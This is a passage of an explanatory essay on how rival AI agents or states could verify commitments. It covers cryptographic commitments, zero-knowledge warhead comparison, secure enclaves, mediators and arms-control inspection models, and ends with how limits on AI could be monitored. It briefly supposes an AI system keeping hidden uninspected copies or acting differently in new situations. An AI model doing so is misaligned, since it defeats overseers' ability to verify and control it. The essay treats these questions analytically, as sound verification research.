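The agents still need a way to read each other's programs without reading each other's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest exposing the code that makes decisions and hiding the code that holds private facts, although *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* doubts that the parts of a capable agent separate so cleanly. The agents could instead put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other fully but can't act outside the box, and they report only what the devices decide. If a copy tries to pass on a secret that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The agents need no human or AI arbitrator, but they must all trust the box.

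### Sealed envelopes and zero-knowledge proofs

Several tools could do part of this work. They differ in what they prove and in what the agents still have to trust.

| Tool | What it can prove | What the agents must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | Someone chose a message before a certain time | Limits on the other side's computing power |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A precise statement is true | The mathematics, plus the equipment if the proof is physical |
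| Secure hardware | A particular chip ran particular code | The chip's maker and the chip's resistance to attack |
| Mediator | Whatever the mediator has checked | The mediator's honesty and skill |
| Jointly built agent | How the new agent will use what it controls | That neither side has held anything back |

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes a game in which one player secretly picks one of two options and seals her choice. The other player guesses which one she picked, and the first player wins only if she opens the envelope and shows that the guess was wrong. Without the envelope, she could change her choice after hearing the guess.

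In a cryptographic commitment, the sender computes a string of digits from her choice and a random number, sends the string, and later sends a key that opens it. A receiver with realistic computing power must not be able to work out the choice from the string alone, and no key can open the string as the other option. But because the string fully determines the choice, a receiver with unlimited computing power could read it at once. This is a concern for anyone who can't estimate a rival's computing power.

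Two rivals could use such envelopes to exchange demands without either adjusting its own demand to the other's. But an envelope doesn't show that its contents are true, since a weak rival can also seal a claim to be strong. The sender can also refuse to open it, which is why the player in the game loses if she destroys her envelope.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain it with two bags of marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that the bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing that number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine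 pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals to check that they match.

If the totals are equal, Bob can be fairly confident that the bags matched. He can't work out how many marbles the bags held because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets. Alice can cheat only by rigging the one pair Bob doesn't check, so she has a one in ten chance of success. If they repeat the test with new buckets, her chance of succeeding both times is one in a hundred.

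### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston developed this idea for nuclear disarmament. An inspector wants to know that an object a country presents for dismantling is a real warhead with all its plutonium, while the country wants to keep the design secret. Earlier proposals relied on information barriers, which measure the secret details but display only a green or red light. The country must be sure that the equipment leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the country has not tampered with it, both of which are harder when the equipment is complicated.

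In the new method, the inspector compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each object onto an array of detectors, which would normally produce something like an X-ray image. The host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of the reference warhead's image. If the reference warhead would add 3,200 counts at one point, the host preloads 1,800 there to bring the total to 5,000, and does the same at every other point to reach the same total. A matching warhead then produces a blank image, while a different object leaves marks.

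A dishonest host could load one array with the negative of a fake. To catch this, the inspector chooses at random which of two preloaded arrays to use on which object. Half the time, the array prepared for the fake ends up on the reference warhead and exposes the fraud. A cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection over five rounds. In slides from a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

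The method began as a computer simulation. In their 2012 conference paper, Glaser and colleagues preloaded both arrays with the same random numbers and compared the results. The simulation detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. They published a fuller version in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), again with calculations showing that it could detect missing material. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then demonstrated the comparison physically, using detectors without electronics, in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

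*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports a test of a different physical method, which passes neutrons through an object and a secret filter together. Inspectors can infer at most the combined mass and isotopes of the two, which gives only an upper limit for the object. A filter containing one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium makes that limit too loose to reveal anything useful. But the field has not settled on a procedure, and *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* describes the best protocol as still not fully worked out.

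These tests show only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a fake, a matching fake can pass. The host may also have other warheads hidden elsewhere, just as an AI system may have copies that nobody has inspected.

### Secure hardware and agents that can forget

Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a hidden program produced a particular result. The rival could seal its program in a cryptographic commitment and prove that the sealed program chose to settle. But the proofs take a lot of computing. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that the proofs worked for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made the computation take 10 to 20 times as long.

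Secure hardware adds much less computing overhead. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. It can prove to outsiders which code it is running through a process called remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a finding that this protection slows recent Nvidia AI chips by at most 7%. Intel, AMD and ARM also supply such technology.

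This saving requires trusting the chip and whoever made it. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by studying how long operations take and which parts of memory a program uses. Better programming can prevent some of these leaks. But a government would have good reason to doubt an attestation from a chip that its rival had designed or had kept in a laboratory for a year.

Schlegel and Sun study how such hardware could let an agent promise to forget information. They imagine an American agent in Moscow who wants to sell the KGB a list of American spies. The KGB won't pay before checking the list, but has no reason to pay after reading it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general. The sale could go ahead if the KGB could read the list and was certain to forget it unless it paid.

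An AI system running in an enclave might be able to forget on purpose, which people can't do reliably. In the running example, the challenger could send an AI delegate into an enclave to examine the rival's secret capability. The delegate would report only a settlement of 80 or a failure to agree, and the enclave would then erase everything else. The challenger would never learn how the capability worked, so it would have less to gain by breaking the agreement. The challenger might still guess a countermeasure from the result, as in the submarine example.

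Companies already use enclaves and attestation to protect AI models and users' data. Negotiation by delegates that forget is still mostly a proposal. Schlegel and Sun's argument for it is game-theoretic, and they say that a related 2025 scheme for nondisclosure agreements between AI systems has difficulty ensuring compliance and preventing leaks. An enclave also can't verify that the rival's data is accurate. If the rival enters test results for a weapon that doesn't exist, the enclave will process them like any other data.

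### Mediators and jointly built agents

A mediator could examine the rival's capability directly and tell the challenger only what to concede. Such a mediator is more powerful than the neutral operator in Fey and Ramsay's analysis, who had to rely on what each side reported. But a mediator who sees both sides' secrets can profit from them.

Sun and colleagues give the example of an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who can see the bids can add a false one of 99 and collect 99. Operators who decide the order of trades on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions, can similarly place their own trades just before or after someone else's. A mediator who vouches for an AI system's code could also take a bribe to lie about it, and perhaps no single agent could prove the fraud.

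Agents could instead monitor a mediator and punish it for cheating. Like other commitments checked only afterwards, this fails when the mediator can gain more from cheating once than it loses to the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention one such case, with a loss of $20 million. A mediator in a dispute over a whole country could expect a far larger bribe.

AI systems might build their own mediator, and *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a much more capable system that would examine the others and judge whether they intended to keep their commitments. If several systems built it together and watched one another, none could easily bias it in secret. But greater intelligence may not be enough to understand another mind. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, far fewer than people have, yet after years of work people still don't understand most of how its nervous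 system produces behaviour. The mediator might also use more resources than the other systems saved by avoiding conflict.

Agents can also use a chain of trust, which takes less work. If A can read B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have worked together before, A and C can make agreements through B. This depends on B being honest and competent, so longer chains have more points of failure.

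The two sides could also combine into a single agent. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* credits Wei Dai with the idea that transparent AI systems could form reliable alliances by merging their utility functions, the formulas that represent what they want. They could do this by building a new agent together and giving it both sides' resources. Each side would know the new agent's code from watching it being built, so neither would need to trust a copy supplied by the other. The challenger and the strong rival might program it to divide the prize 20 to 80.

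But a joint agent can't control resources that nobody gave it. If the rival keeps a hidden army, it can take its 80 and then attack. The handover is also risky, because whoever goes first is weaker until the other follows. Handing over in small stages would reduce that risk but not reveal a hidden reserve.

### What a proof about a computation leaves out

An attestation can show which program a chip ran without revealing the program's goals. If the program is a neural network, its commitments may be spread across billions of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems will be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Neither a record of past computations nor a set of passed tests can rule out that the program will choose differently in a new situation.

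Proving that an agent has at least a certain amount of strength is easier than proving that it has no more. A rival that wants 80 has to show only enough capability to justify the demand, and can keep the rest secret. Even this does not prove an 80% chance of winning, which also depends on the challenger's forces. But if the rival promises not to attack, it has to show that it has no undeclared means of attack. Testing declared warheads or computers cannot establish this, so someone has to search the places the rival did not declare.

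### When inspection is itself a threat

Inspecting a rival may expose it to attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. States spent about 2.2% of world output on their militaries in 2016 and could have saved much of this by agreeing to the same balance of power at a lower level of arms. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by giving inspectors enough access. They therefore ask why states refuse this access.

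In one model, inspections under an agreement must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather attack. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 4 a year, succeeds 20% of the time, and is worth 50 if it does. A state that starts one expects to gain 0.2 × 50 − 4 = 6. Suppose also that the state would lose benefits worth 10 if the programme succeeded or inspectors found it. It will comply only if the chance of losing those benefits is at least 60%. Success accounts for 20 percentage points of that, so inspectors must find at least half of the programmes that have not yet succeeded.

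Suppose the inspecting side gets at most 40 from the agreement and would get 20 by attacking without any inspections. Perfect inspections would raise the value of attacking to 70 by revealing targets, and partial inspections would raise it in proportion. Inspections must find at least half of all programmes to deter cheating, but at that rate attacking would be worth 45, so the inspecting side would attack. No level of inspection would therefore both deter cheating and keep the other side safe. If perfect inspections raised the value of attacking only to 50, any detection rate between 50% and about 67% would meet both requirements.

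In Coe and Vaynman's model, some agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, even if cheating could quickly produce a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, a side that cheated would face the same response as if there had been no agreement, so the agreement would give it no head start. Coe and Vaynman first assume that only one side can arm, then show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both can.

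Their clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence could not make up for the missing access. Iraq had hidden parts of its programmes for years, and outsiders discovered them only after Saddam's son-in-law defected.

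Baliga and Sjöström explain the same case by arguing that Saddam benefited from doubt about his weapons. He could have had this motive and also feared spying, but the two motives suggest different remedies. A safer form of inspection would help a leader who feared spying, but a leader who wanted his enemies to think he was armed would refuse that too.

Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern between the world wars. Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they might reveal weaknesses, and France would not accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreements of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without help from the other side. During the Cold War, the superpowers likewise agreed mainly on weapons they could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in a few cases, including the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, where inspections seemed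 to pose little other risk.

These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how important the cases are but doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. Governments may have had other reasons to refuse, such as pressure from hawks at home. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement only because the other side won't accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them. This seems too strong, since some hawks may oppose any limit on their own country's weapons.

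Better technology does not necessarily help verification. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as monitoring. Zero-knowledge methods are more promising because they give inspectors an answer without revealing the underlying details. But they work on objects the host has presented, and inspectors still have to enter bases and factories to search for undeclared ones.

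### Agreements about AI

Limits on AI would face a severe form of this problem. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be harder to monitor when a forbidden capability is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian technology, and they give cyber weapons as an example. A trained AI model has all three features. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors would see much that had nothing to do with the agreement.

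An article in the online security magazine War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. It recommends asking what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else they would learn, and whether they would detect a violation in time. It warns that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable. A side that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has less reason to accept limits. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if cheating brings a larger gain, inspections must catch it more often, which usually requires them to be more intrusive.

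The technical tools would help with parts of such an agreement. Rival developers could send their real conditions for slowing down to a program in an enclave, which would report only whether the conditions were compatible. A refusal would then reveal little about either side's position. But the developers could lie about their conditions, and even after an agreement, each would still need to check that the other had slowed down.

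Attested chips could help with those checks by reporting what they had run without exposing the model, but only if the developer had declared them. Large data centres are hard to hide, but one that is training a forbidden model may look the same from the outside as one serving ordinary customers.
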